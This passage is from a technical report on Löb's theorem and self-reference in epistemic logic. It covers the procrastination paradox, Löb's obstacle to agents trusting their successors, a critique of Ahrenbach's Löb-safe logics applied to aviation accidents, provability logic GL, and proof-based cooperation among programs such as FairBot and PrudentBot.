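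Another approach is to make pressing the button worth less the longer the agent waits. If pressing it t steps from now is worth 0.9ᵗ, then pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so a sound theory cannot prove that waiting is just as good. A comment in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that such discounting probably allows a proof that the agent acts optimally. But it also gives a reason we might not want such values. With discounting, a wonderful civilization that existed for some finite time and then died out would be almost as good as one that existed indefinitely.

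### What this does to the safe-action rule

An agent in DASL acts only if it believes the action is safe. This rule uses belief where a proof-based rule uses proof, and Löb's theorem affects both in the same way. The following derivation is original to this report.

Let s be the safety precondition of an action a. Suppose belief meets the Löb conditions, including a Löb sentence for s, and the agent considers its beliefs about safety reliable:

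1. B(B s → s). The agent believes that if it believes a to be safe, then a is safe.
2. B(B s → s) → B s. This is Löb's theorem.
3. B s. From lines 1 and 2.

The derivation uses no information about the action a, so the agent believes that every action is safe, and the rule no longer excludes any of them. An agent in DASL cannot avoid line 1 by being more cautious, because KD45 proves that line for every sentence.

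The rule fails even if we add a Löb sentence only for s. Adding Löb sentences for every formula makes KD45 inconsistent, but adding this one does not, as the two-world model of the Air France pilot shows. In that model, s means that the aircraft is in Normal Law, which is true at world 1 and false at world 2, and the belief arrows from both worlds lead to world 1. Let ψ also be true at world 1 and false at world 2. Then B ψ is true at both worlds, so B ψ → s is true at world 1 and false at world 2. The model therefore satisfies ψ ↔ (B ψ → s) at both worlds.

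A pilot can no longer believe that the input is unsafe, because he would then believe both s and ¬s, which belief consistency forbids. Nobody can know that it is unsafe either, since knowledge implies belief. So ¬K ¬s is a theorem, and Unsafety Delivery (¬s → K ¬s) can hold only if the input is never unsafe. The same is true of Safety Negative Introspection (¬s → K ¬K s), because in DASL B s is equivalent to ¬K ¬K s. Ahrenbach's monitor is supposed to make pilots aware of danger, but in this logic no pilot could become aware of it. If some other input is safe only outside Normal Law, adding a Löb sentence for its safety precondition too makes the logic inconsistent, since the pilot would have to believe both preconditions.

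*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a related hazard for a system that decides which claims to endorse. If the system trusts its own verification of a claim, it will end up endorsing it. The paper's main example is a claim that becomes true once the system endorses it, so the endorsement is not a mistake. The pilot's case is worse, because believing that the aircraft is in Normal Law does not make it true.

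We could instead give up line 1, but then we must also give up axiom 5 for belief, which implies line 1. The agent can then use evidence to form the belief that an action is safe, and act on that belief. But suppose the action is to hand the controls to an autopilot with the same beliefs and the same rule. To believe that this is safe without predicting the autopilot's control inputs, the agent would have to believe that each input is safe if the autopilot believes it is. Since the two have the same beliefs, this is line 1 again. So with Löb sentences, the rule either excludes no actions or prevents the agent from delegating to an equal.

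### Is the obstacle real?

Some critics think the obstacle comes from a misreading of Löb's theorem. They argue that anyone who acts on a proof already assumes that their logic describes the world correctly. This assumption is not a theorem of the logic and does not need to be, because it concerns the relation between the logic's formulas and the world, which the logic does not describe. Once an agent makes the assumption, it applies to proofs from any source, so the agent can rely on proofs found by a faster computer just as it relies on its own.

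Löb's Obstacle concerns proofs that nobody has found yet. The old version of the flight computer has to decide whether to install a new version that will later act on proofs the old version will never check. The critics are right that if the new version presents a proof in T that an input is safe, the old version can check it and reach the same conclusion.

If the agent doesn't use its assumption when deciding what to approve, it rejects the new version as before. If it does use the assumption, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, T plus "whatever T proves is true." As with T₁ and T₀, it can then approve a successor that uses T, but not one that makes the same assumption and uses it in the same way. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that Löb's theorem is about what arithmetic can prove about itself, "not merely what we believe about PA from outside" (PA is Peano arithmetic).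 Our belief that the flight computer's theory is sound is not enough, because the computer has to use that assumption in its own decisions.

The critics might answer that the successor does not need the assumption, since it only has to produce valid proofs in T. This works if, instead of requiring a proof that the new version's inputs will be safe, we let the computer install any version that preserves the proof checker and the rule for installing new versions, which it can confirm by inspecting the code. Every later input would then come with a proof in T that it is safe, and if T is sound, every input would be safe. The computer would know that the inputs are provably safe, but not that they are safe.

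The rule has two drawbacks. No later version could ever replace T with a better theory. The rule also prevents unsafe actions without ensuring that anything gets done. An agent that waits at every step keeps its checker intact forever and never presses the button. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a flight computer whose main task is to avoid certain inputs, but they are much harder to accept for an agent that is supposed to improve its own reasoning, which is the case Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had in mind. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes something similar for programming languages in which a program can inspect and modify itself. Each modification must carry a proof, so that we can establish properties of the whole system even though it changes while running.

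Another objection is that real systems do not search for proofs before they act, so the obstacle may be irrelevant to them. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but reply that it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code when an agent needs very high confidence. An agent may need such confidence if it makes frequent modifications. To have an even chance of making a billion modifications without a mistake, it must keep its error rate to about seven in ten billion per modification.

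They also point out that the button argument requires only that the agent trust its successor enough, and that it applies in almost the same form to one system that uses probabilities instead of proofs. In comments published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher adds that the systems they have in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The problem is therefore plausibly more general, but one probabilistic example does not show how general it is.

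### Trust without proof

Recent work mostly requires less than a proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) takes as given that the obstacle prevents an agent from fully certifying a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies agents that must verify a modification before adopting it, and connects the limits of that verification to classical results about what programs can compute.

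Demski and colleagues say that one stage of an agent trusts a later stage if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that later stage. They study agents that maximize expected utility, because Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action you would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation you are in.

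One version of this theory, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete plan for all situations in a single computation. If a plan's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, as Demski and colleagues assume, then any plan that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying, because an agent that makes only one decision has no later decisions to trust.

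The older version, UDT 1.0, chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose the agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and we erase its memory of the first choice before it makes the second. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be red with probability p, red has an expected value of 5p dollars and green 10(1 − p) dollars, so it chooses red whenever p is more than 2/3. An agent that expects such situations has a reason to turn itself into one that plans all its actions together.

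To prove that this agent trusts itself, Demski and colleagues therefore have to exclude such situations. Their simplest way is, in effect, to assume that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". They replace this with narrower assumptions, including Faith in Joint Argmax. Roughly, the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving another choice to its own maximizing as by fixing that choice now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* states the resulting theorem, that the agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, and tries to extend it to agents with limited computing power. Faith in Joint Argmax is still a form of self-trust. Löb's theorem does not prevent a probabilistic agent from having it, but the proof assumes it without explaining why an agent should have it.

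## Relaxing introspection, and whether that is enough

Every minimal inconsistent set for belief includes positive or negative introspection, so an obvious remedy is to give up both. Ahrenbach does this in his paper on Löb-safe logics. He keeps the truth axiom and belief consistency but drops all the introspection axioms. He also replaces Strong Belief (B φ → B K φ), which he now calls Overconfident Belief, with a weaker requirement that beliefs have some support.

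### Two logics without introspection

Ahrenbach builds a logic on each of two versions of the weaker requirement. He calls the logics LSED^R and LSED^S, for "Löb-safe epistemic doxastic logic" ("doxastic" means "about belief"), with R for "reasonable" and S for "supported". The table shows which principles are axioms of each logic, with the static part of DASL for comparison.

| Principle | DASL | LSED^R | LSED^S |
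|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom K for knowledge and for belief | yes | yes | yes |
| Truth: K φ → φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Belief consistency: B φ → ¬B ¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Knowledge entails belief: K φ → B φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Axioms 4 and 5 for belief | yes | no | no |
| B φ → K B φ | yes | no | no |
| Overconfident Belief: B φ → B K φ | yes | no | no |
| Reasonable Belief: B φ → ¬B ¬K φ | no | yes | no |
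| Supported Belief: B φ → ¬K ¬K φ | no | no | yes |

The rules are modus ponens and necessitation for knowledge. Necessitation for belief follows, because the agent believes whatever it knows.

A pilot who glimpses the runway through a gap in the clouds may believe that it is free, but be unsure whether so short a glimpse gave her knowledge. Overconfident Belief rules out such a pilot, because it requires her to believe that she knows. Reasonable Belief requires only that she not believe that she lacks knowledge, and Supported Belief requires only that she not *know* that she lacks it. Ahrenbach's reading is that under Reasonable Belief the agent must have some reason to think that it knows φ, while under Overconfident Belief it must have no reason to think that it doesn't. He considers Overconfident Belief too demanding for a cautious person. Supported Belief is one direction of Stalnaker's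 equivalence between B φ and ¬K ¬K φ.

The other omissions follow from the decision to avoid positive introspection for belief, B φ → B B φ (axiom 4). The principle B φ → K B φ must be omitted because it implies axiom 4 when combined with K φ → B φ. Negative introspection (axiom 5) must be omitted because it yields axiom 4 in any normal logic that proves B φ → ¬B ¬B φ, as the derivation of axiom 4 in S5 shows. Reasonable Belief implies this formula, because an agent that leaves open that it knows φ also leaves open that it believes φ.

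Belief consistency, on the other hand, could be dropped from both lists because it follows from the other assumptions. If an agent believed a contradiction, Supported Belief would imply that, for all the agent knows, it knows a contradiction. But by the truth axiom and necessitation, the agent knows that it does not know a contradiction. The same argument works for Reasonable Belief.

### The frame conditions

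Both new axioms are Sahlqvist formulas, so we can read off their frame conditions, and both logics are complete for the frames that meet them. The same procedure as for axiom 4 gives:

- **Reasonable Belief:** each world w has a belief arrow to some world z whose knowledge arrows lead only to worlds that w's belief arrows also reach.
- **Supported Belief:** each world w has a knowledge arrow to some world z of this kind.

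Ahrenbach derives the right formulas but describes them too strongly. He describes Reasonable Belief as requiring a belief arrow to every world reached by a belief arrow followed by a knowledge arrow, which is the condition for Overconfident Belief. Since every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow, this would make the belief arrows transitive and bring back axiom 4. His description of Supported Belief would require a belief arrow to every world reached by two successive knowledge arrows. Since every world has a knowledge arrow to itself, every knowledge arrow would then be a belief arrow, and knowledge and belief would coincide. These mistakes do not affect the completeness proofs, which rely on the formulas.

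### Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach calls a logic Löb safe if each of its operators either lacks one of the Löb conditions or has an accessibility relation that is not serial. Both operators of his new logics are serial and normal, and he insists on keeping the Löb sentences, so the remaining condition, axiom 4, must fail for both. It fails for both in the following model, where the knowledge arrows are the belief arrows plus a loop at every world.

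| World | φ | Belief arrows to | Knowledge arrows to | B φ | K φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | y, z | w, y, z | true | true |
| y | true | u | y, u | false | false |
| z | true | z | z | true | true |
| u | false | u | u | false | false |

The agent believes φ at w because φ is true at y and z. But it does not believe φ at y, so at w it does not believe that it believes φ. The same model refutes positive introspection for knowledge, since K φ is true at w and false at y. Ahrenbach's proof covers only belief, but his definition requires both.

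The model meets the condition for Reasonable Belief. At w, the required world is z, whose only knowledge arrow leads to itself. Each of the other three worlds has a single belief arrow, and the world it reaches is the required one.

It also shows how little these agents may know about their own beliefs. At y the agent believes ¬φ, so at w it believes φ but leaves open that it believes ¬φ. The earlier logics unrealistically gave agents perfect access to their beliefs, but it is no more realistic for a pilot to believe that the runway is free while wondering whether she believes that it is blocked. The only remaining principle of introspection about belief is that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it doesn't believe φ.

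Ahrenbach also gives a two-world model in which Löb's theorem fails for belief, so an agent in these logics can trust itself about p without believing p. The belief arrows run from w to v and from v to itself, and p is false at v. B p is therefore false at v, so B p → p is true there. At w the agent believes B p → p but does not believe p, which makes B(B p → p) → B p false at w.

### The accident inference survives

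The new logics have no operators for action, but we can add those of DASL, with the weaker form of PR that says an agent acts only if it believes the action is safe. Let s again be the safety precondition of the nose-up input. The derivation for Air France 447 becomes shorter:

1. ¬s. The input was unsafe.
2. B s. The pilot made the input, so he believed that it was safe.
3. ¬K s. From line 1 and the truth axiom.
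4. ¬K ¬K s. From line 2 by Supported Belief.

With Reasonable Belief, line 2 gives ¬B ¬K s, and line 4 follows because knowledge implies belief. The pilot still did not know that the input was safe, and did not know that he did not know it.

Ahrenbach's earlier derivations reached this conclusion through B K s, the claim that the pilot believed he *knew* the input was safe. For Copa 201, this meant that the captain believed he knew what the backup indicator showed. The new derivation needs only a weaker claim, under which the captain may have doubted whether he knew this, as long as he did not conclude that he didn't. The practical result for the cockpit monitor is unchanged, since a pilot who knows that he does not know the input to be safe still does not make it.

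Reasonable Belief also avoids Overconfident Belief's problem with margins for error. When the pilot judges by eye that the distance is at least 10 km, she only has to leave open that she knows this, and so leave open that the distance is at least 13 km. She does not have to believe that it is at least 13 km, so the argument no longer leads her to believe that it is at least 1,000 km.

We can check this in the model where she cannot rule out any distance within 3 km of the true one. If her belief arrows are the same as her knowledge arrows, all the axioms of LSED^R hold. When the true distance is 20 km, she believes that the distance is at least 17 km and believes the margin principle, without contradiction.

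In that model, however, she cannot believe more than she knows under Reasonable Belief. The principle requires some distance z such that her beliefs leave open every distance within 3 km of z. But her beliefs leave open only distances within 3 km of the true one, so z must be the true distance, and her beliefs must leave open everything her knowledge does. To believe more than she knows, she must leave open a situation in which her eyesight is better than it really is. Many overconfident judgments seem to fit this description.

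The remedy makes weaker assumptions than DASL and still supports the accident analysis. The next three calculations test whether it also does what Ahrenbach designed it for. They are this reference's own, as are the other models and derivations in the rest of this part unless the text names a source.

### First calculation: the two logics are one

Ahrenbach proves that Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief, and calls LSED^S the weaker logic. But Supported Belief also implies Reasonable Belief. Let χ be φ ∧ ¬K φ ("φ, and I do not know that φ").

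1. ¬K χ. An agent that knew χ would know φ, and by the truth axiom it would also not know φ.
2. K ¬K χ. Necessitation on line 1.
3. ¬B χ. Supported Belief for χ is B χ → ¬K ¬K χ, and line 2 rules out the "then" part.
4. B φ ∧ B ¬K φ → B χ. An agent that believes two sentences believes their conjunction.
5. B φ → ¬B ¬K φ. From lines 3 and 4. This is Reasonable Belief.

The frame conditions lead to the same result. Under Supported Belief, w has a knowledge arrow to some world z whose knowledge arrows lead only to worlds that w's belief arrows reach. Since z has a knowledge arrow to itself, w also has a belief arrow to z, as Reasonable Belief requires.

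LSED^R and LSED^S therefore have the same theorems, so we can call both LSED. Ahrenbach distinguishes what seems possible to the agent from what is possible given its evidence, but the distinction does not affect which beliefs this logic allows.

The proof also shows that the shared axiom is equivalent to ¬B(φ ∧ ¬K φ), which means that nobody believes a sentence of the form "φ, but I do not know that φ". This is plausible if belief means conviction, but less so if knowledge means having a proof. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* gives the example of a mathematician who accepts the four-colour theorem because he trusts Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved it with a computer, but is sure he will never find a proof himself. He wants to say that the theorem is true and that he does not know it, and if he believes this, he is not an agent of LSED.

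### Second calculation: knowledge and the knower paradox

LSED keeps the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge. The knower paradox needs only these two principles, so adding ψ ↔ ¬K ψ ("I do not know this sentence") to LSED makes it inconsistent.

Dropping positive introspection does not help. Alexander and Pedersen's remedy is to stop requiring the agent to know that its knowledge is true, and they found that adding positive introspection does no harm.

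A general result makes it unnecessary to repeat the consistency proof for every axiom a critic might propose. It covers any background theory T that remains true of an agent who knows exactly what follows from a larger theory, no matter which larger theory containing T is used. For positive introspection, the larger theory must also contain K φ whenever it contains φ. So positive introspection for knowledge neither causes the contradiction nor prevents us from removing it.

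The sentence ψ ↔ ¬K ψ is the Löb sentence for a contradiction, so LSED is inconsistent with a Löb sentence even though it counts as Löb safe. The definition of Löb safety depends on whether the *proof of Löb's theorem* works for each operator, but a Löb sentence can cause a contradiction without that theorem.

### Third calculation: belief

Belief has no truth axiom in LSED, so we need a different argument. It uses the sentence "I do not believe this sentence":

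1. B ψ → ¬B ¬K ψ. This is Reasonable Belief.
2. ¬B ¬K ψ → ¬B ¬B ψ. The agent believes whatever it knows, and this is a theorem. So if it believed that it does not believe ψ, it would also believe that it does not know ψ.
3. B ψ → ¬B ¬B ψ. From lines 1 and 2.
4. ψ ↔ ¬B ψ. Assumed as a theorem.
5. B ψ → B ¬B ψ. Necessitation and axiom K on line 4.
6. ¬B ψ. From lines 3 and 5.
7. ψ. From lines 4 and 6.
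8. B ψ. Necessitation on line 7, which contradicts line 6.

This is close to the believer paradox, which derives line 3 from positive introspection and belief consistency. Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, but his new axiom brings back the one consequence of it that the paradox depends on.

The calculation uses neither the truth axiom nor any introspection axiom. If we also gave up the truth axiom for knowledge, the second calculation would fail, but belief would still be inconsistent.

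In the accident analysis, line 4 of the shorter derivation for Air France 447 is an instance of Supported Belief, the principle that lets an observer infer a pilot's ignorance from his control input. But Supported Belief implies Reasonable Belief, by the first calculation, so if Supported Belief holds for every sentence, it also makes the pilot's beliefs inconsistent once he can consider the sentence ψ.

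### What the completeness proof establishes

Ahrenbach's results about LSED are correct. The logic is complete for its frames, and the two-world model meets the frame conditions, so the axioms alone do not prove Löb's theorem. But these results do not show whether the axioms remain consistent when we add Löb sentences.

If ψ ↔ ¬B ψ is a theorem, it must be true at every world of every model of the extended logic. But it cannot be true at v in the two-world model, because the only belief arrow from v leads back to v, so the agent believes ψ there exactly when ψ is true. The two-world model, which shows that Löb's theorem is underivable, is therefore not a model of an agent that has the sentence ψ. By the third calculation, no frame for LSED gives a model of such an agent.

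The two-world model also meets the frame conditions of KD45 and S4, so they pass the same test. If this countermodel were enough to clear LSED, it would also clear the logics he rejects.

The definition of "Löb safe" has a similar problem. One of the Löb conditions is that Löb sentences are available. S5's ordinary language has no such sentences, so S5 counts as Löb safe. Ahrenbach avoids this by treating the condition as always satisfied, since people can understand Löb sentences. This is reasonable, but the condition then has to count as satisfied for LSED too.

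To support his definition, he proves that a logic is unsound if it derives Löb's theorem for a serial operator. To conclude that LSED is safe, he would also need the converse, that a logic is safe if it does not derive the theorem, but his argument does not show this.

An earlier result restricts which frames can be used for languages with a predicate in place of an operator. Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch (2003), in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, add a predicate □ to the language of arithmetic and ask which frames can interpret it in the usual way, so that □ applies to a sentence at a world exactly when the sentence is true at all accessible worlds. Many frames cannot, including all reflexive ones. Completeness for a class of frames is therefore little help if none of them can interpret the sentences we care about.

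### Sentences that are true but not theorems

The best reply on Ahrenbach's behalf is that a self-referential biconditional should hold only at the actual world. If the biconditional isn't a theorem, necessitation doesn't apply to it, and the second and third calculations both fail.

*The Rule of Global Necessitation* makes this idea precise. It divides axioms into global ones, which the agent thoroughly trusts, and local ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. We may infer K φ from a proof of φ only if the proof uses no local axioms. (The paper's informal statement of the rule has "global" in place of "local" here, but its formal definition excludes the local axioms.) The four-colour theorem is a local axiom for the mathematician who trusts the computer proof.

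The reply makes LSED consistent with Löb sentences for every φ at once. This can be shown with a model that has the same arrows as the two-world model and, for each φ, a new atom ψ that is true at w and false at v. The agent neither knows nor believes ψ at w, so "If I believe ψ, then φ" is true there whatever φ is. Since ψ is also true at w, the biconditional holds there. The same argument works with "know" in place of "believe".

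But this also works for KD45 and S5, the logics that the reply was supposed to rule out. We can use the same belief arrows for KD45. For S5, we add a knowledge arrow from v back to w, and ψ is still not known at w. If Löb sentences are only locally true, both logics are consistent with them too. Ahrenbach's case against those logics depends on applying necessitation to the biconditional. In his derivation of Löb's theorem, the Löb sentence already appears inside a box, as something the agent knows or believes.

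LSED has an advantage in the intermediate case, where the agent believes the biconditional although it is not a theorem. For example, a pilot may learn from a wiring diagram that a lamp is on (p) exactly when she does not believe that it is on. She can believe this biconditional in LSED but not in KD45.

| World | p | Belief arrows to | Knowledge arrows to | B p | p ↔ ¬B p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
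| 1 | true | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | false | true |
| 2 | false | 3 | 2, 3 | true | true |
| 3 | true | 3 | 3 | true | false |

At world 1, the biconditional is true at every world she cannot rule out, so she knows how the lamp is wired. At world 2, she does not believe the biconditional, because it is false at world 3. So at world 1, she believes it without believing that she believes it.

This is unavoidable. By lines 3 and 5 of the third calculation, it is a theorem that anyone who believes the biconditional does not believe p. So if she believed that she believes the biconditional, she would also believe that she does not believe p. She would then conclude that the lamp is on, and so believe p after all. The pilot in LSED can therefore believe the wiring diagram only if she does not believe that she believes it.

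The following table compares the logics for the sentence "I do not know this sentence" or "I do not believe this sentence".

| Status of the biconditional | S5, knowledge | KD45, belief | LSED, knowledge | LSED, belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |
| Known or believed, but not a theorem | inconsistent | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent, if the agent does not believe that it believes it |
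| True at the actual world only | consistent | consistent | consistent | consistent |

LSED does better than KD45 in one cell, and for knowledge it does no better than S5.

The local reading also has a problem that does not depend on the comparison. It suits the lamp, because a pilot might not know the contingent fact of how it is wired, but it does not suit a sentence, because the biconditional states what the sentence means. Someone who understands "I do not believe this sentence" knows that it is true exactly when they do not believe it. Ahrenbach defines a reflective agent as one that can form beliefs and knowledge about self-referential sentences, so an agent that does not know what such a sentence means hardly fits the definition.

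We don't have this choice in a language with arithmetic, because the diagonal lemma proves the biconditional from very weak axioms. An agent that did not know it would be ignorant of elementary arithmetic. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* therefore treats the axioms of arithmetic as global. It makes the truth axiom local instead.

### Belief without the new axiom

Reasonable Belief makes belief inconsistent in LSED, so we could remove it and keep only belief consistency, axiom K, necessitation and K φ → B φ. The knower paradox would still affect knowledge, but sentences about belief would no longer lead to a contradiction. A model can also preserve the accident inference if we require Supported Belief only for plain facts, such as which mode the aircraft is in. Here s is the safety precondition, and ψ is "I do not believe this sentence".

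| World | s | ψ | Belief arrow to | Knowledge arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | true | true | 1b | 1a, 1b |
| 1b | true | false | 1a | 1a, 1b |
| 2a | false | true | 1b | all four |
| 2b | false | false | 1a | all four |

The biconditional ψ ↔ ¬B ψ is true at all four worlds, so it can be a theorem. At 2a and 2b, where the input is unsafe, the pilot believes s but does not know it. He also does not know that he does not know s, because his knowledge arrows reach worlds where he does know s. Supported Belief holds for every sentence about the aircraft and fails only for sentences that involve ψ.

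The accident analysis never depended on those sentences. Positive introspection and Overconfident Belief also hold for plain facts in this model, and only their application to the self-referential sentence has to be given up. This suggests that Ahrenbach weakened his axioms in the wrong place.

Belief consistency still causes a problem if the language is richer. *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result* (Stern, 2017) discusses a theorem about truth predicates that Vann McGee proved in 1985. The theorem applies to a belief predicate that obeys belief consistency, axiom K and necessitation in a language with arithmetic. Instead of positive introspection, it assumes a quantifier axiom, which states that if the agent believes of each number that it has some property, the agent believes that all numbers have it.

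McGee's proof uses iterated belief. An agent *fully* believes φ if it believes φ, believes that it believes φ, and so on without end. We can express full belief in a single formula using arithmetic, and the diagonal lemma then gives a sentence γ equivalent to "I do not fully believe γ".

1. If the agent fully believes a sentence, it believes that it fully believes it. It believes each of the infinitely many statements "I believe it", "I believe that I believe it" and so on, and the quantifier axiom combines them into one belief.
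2. Suppose the agent fully believes γ. Then it believes γ, and so believes that it does not fully believe γ. By line 1, it also believes that it does. Belief consistency forbids this.
3. So the agent does not fully believe γ, and γ is true. We have now proved γ.
4. By necessitation, the agent believes γ. By necessitation again, it believes that it believes γ, and so on for each further level.

The theory thus proves each of the infinitely many statements that make up full belief in γ, and also proves that they are not all true. Logicians call such a theory ω-inconsistent. It might not prove a contradiction, but it cannot be true of the ordinary natural numbers. The theories in the procrastination paradox had the same defect.

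Line 1 is positive introspection for full belief, which the quantifier axiom provides even if the agent lacks introspection about its beliefs. Stern shows that if we may also infer a general statement from all its instances, full belief satisfies all the conditions for Löb's theorem, which implies McGee's result. He cites a remark by Halbach and colleagues that "in the end all limitative results can be derived from Löb's theorem".

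In a model, a full-belief arrow runs from one world to another whenever a chain of belief arrows connects them, so full-belief arrows are transitive even if belief arrows are not. According to Stern, a frame can interpret a self-referential belief predicate only if the frame with full-belief arrows in place of belief arrows can too, and Löb's theorem must then be true at every world of that second frame. If the belief arrows are serial, so are the full-belief arrows, and the instance of Löb's theorem for a contradiction is false at every world of a serial frame. So if every world contains only the ordinary numbers, no serial frame, transitive or not, can interpret the predicate.

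This result does not apply to the model with worlds 1a to 2b, because its language has no quantifiers. In a language with quantifiers, we could give up the quantifier axiom and let an agent believe each instance of a generalization without believing the generalization. This is plausible for people, who never go through infinitely many instances. But the axiom holds whenever every world contains the same numbers, so giving it up means abandoning the simplest kind of possible-worlds model.

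## Other ways to keep self-reference

Ahrenbach's Löb-safe logics give up introspection, but "I do not know this sentence" still makes them inconsistent. Other logicians have given up the truth axiom, the agent's knowledge of that axiom, the usual way of writing the axiom, classical logic, or all-or-nothing belief. These remedies differ in how much the agent can still say about itself, especially about whether its beliefs are reliable.

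### Modest reasoners

The provability logic GL has axiom K, necessitation and Löb's formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Positive introspection follows from these, but the truth axiom and belief consistency do not. An agent that obeys GL is a modest reasoner in Smullyan's sense, because it believes "if I believe φ, then φ" only when it already believes φ.

We can see how GL handles self-reference in a model whose worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with arrows from each world to every lower-numbered one. What the agent believes at a world depends only on what is true at lower worlds, so we can work out where "I do not believe this sentence" is true by starting at world 0. No arrows leave world 0, so the agent believes everything there, and the sentence is false. Every higher world has an arrow to world 0, where the sentence is false, so the agent does not believe the sentence at any higher world,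 and it is true at all of them.

The sentence is therefore true at exactly the worlds where the agent's beliefs are consistent, and GL proves this equivalence. GL also proves that a Löb sentence for φ is equivalent to □φ → φ. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin showed that whenever the self-reference occurs inside a box, GL proves the sentence equivalent to one that does not refer to itself. So a modest reasoner can consider these sentences and work out what they mean.

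The agent can't believe that its beliefs are consistent unless they are inconsistent. At world 1 its beliefs are consistent, but it believes they are inconsistent, because the only world compatible with them is world 0, where they are inconsistent. At higher worlds it leaves open whether they are consistent. Such an agent can still use the safe-action rule, but it can't delegate to an equal.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

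Löb's theorem can also help agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

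When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Let a mean that the first cooperates and b that the second does, and let □ mean that arithmetic proves the sentence. Then a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a are theorems, and we can reason as follows:

1. □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b). Whoever proves a conjunction can prove its parts.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b). From the definitions of the two programs.
3. □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b). From lines 1 and 2.
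4. □(a ∧ b). Necessitation on line 3, then Löb's theorem.
5. a ∧ b. From lines 3 and 4.

Both programs cooperate, and the proof doesn't require them to have the same code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that this is an advantage over CliqueBot, an older program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

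FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so misses a chance to exploit it. PrudentBot does better. It cooperates if two conditions both hold: arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate with it, and arithmetic plus the statement "arithmetic is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects.

We can find out what these programs do by evaluating their definitions along the chain of worlds used above. A program's actual choice is the value that stays the same from some world onwards.

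| World | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against DefectBot | PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 1 | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| 3 and above | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |

FairBot defects against DefectBot at every world except world 0, so "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is equivalent to "arithmetic is consistent". Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot would defect against FairBot if it did not use the stronger theory for its second search.

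### Limits on proof length

These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real program can do. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", considers only proofs of at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues report a result by Critch and others that two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate if k is large enough, even though it might seem that the first has to prove that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, until the limit runs out.

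The reason is a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Suppose arithmetic proves that, for all large k, if a statement p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, arithmetic proves p(k) for all large k. The usual derivation of Löb's theorem still works with length limits. Some steps need a slightly longer proof than the one they start from, but the limits leave room for this when k is large.

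A length limit makes self-trust provable in a trivial sense. For any fixed k, arithmetic proves "if some proof of at most k symbols shows that this input is safe, then it is safe". Only finitely many texts are that short, so a proof in arithmetic can check them all. If one of them is such a proof, arithmetic proves that the input is safe. If none is, arithmetic proves that the "if" part is false. The statement follows in both cases. But a proof that checks every text generally needs far more than k symbols, so a flight computer limited to k symbols can't use it. And by the ordinary version of Löb's theorem, arithmetic can't prove the statement for all k at once unless it proves that the input is safe.

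Duclaux and colleagues specify a concrete proof system for such programs and check their results in Lean 4, a proof assistant. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they prove that it does. They also settle the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot under limits on proof length. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Without length limits, the chain of worlds shows that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

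### True knowledge that the agent cannot vouch for

A modest reasoner may be right about everything it believes, even though it cannot believe this in general. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* describes such an agent with the logic GLS. In GLS, the axioms of GL are global but the truth axiom is local, so necessitation does not apply to the truth axiom.

Alexander and Pedersen's remedy for the knower paradox has the same structure. Let A be the theory that contains axiom K, all logical truths with a K in front, and κ ↔ K ¬κ ("the agent knows that this sentence is false"). For every sentence in A, A also contains the statement that the agent knows it. The truth axiom is not in A. Alexander and Pedersen build a model in which the agent knows exactly what follows from A and κ is false. We can check that everything holds:

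1. Axiom K is true, because if φ → ψ and φ follow from A, so does ψ.
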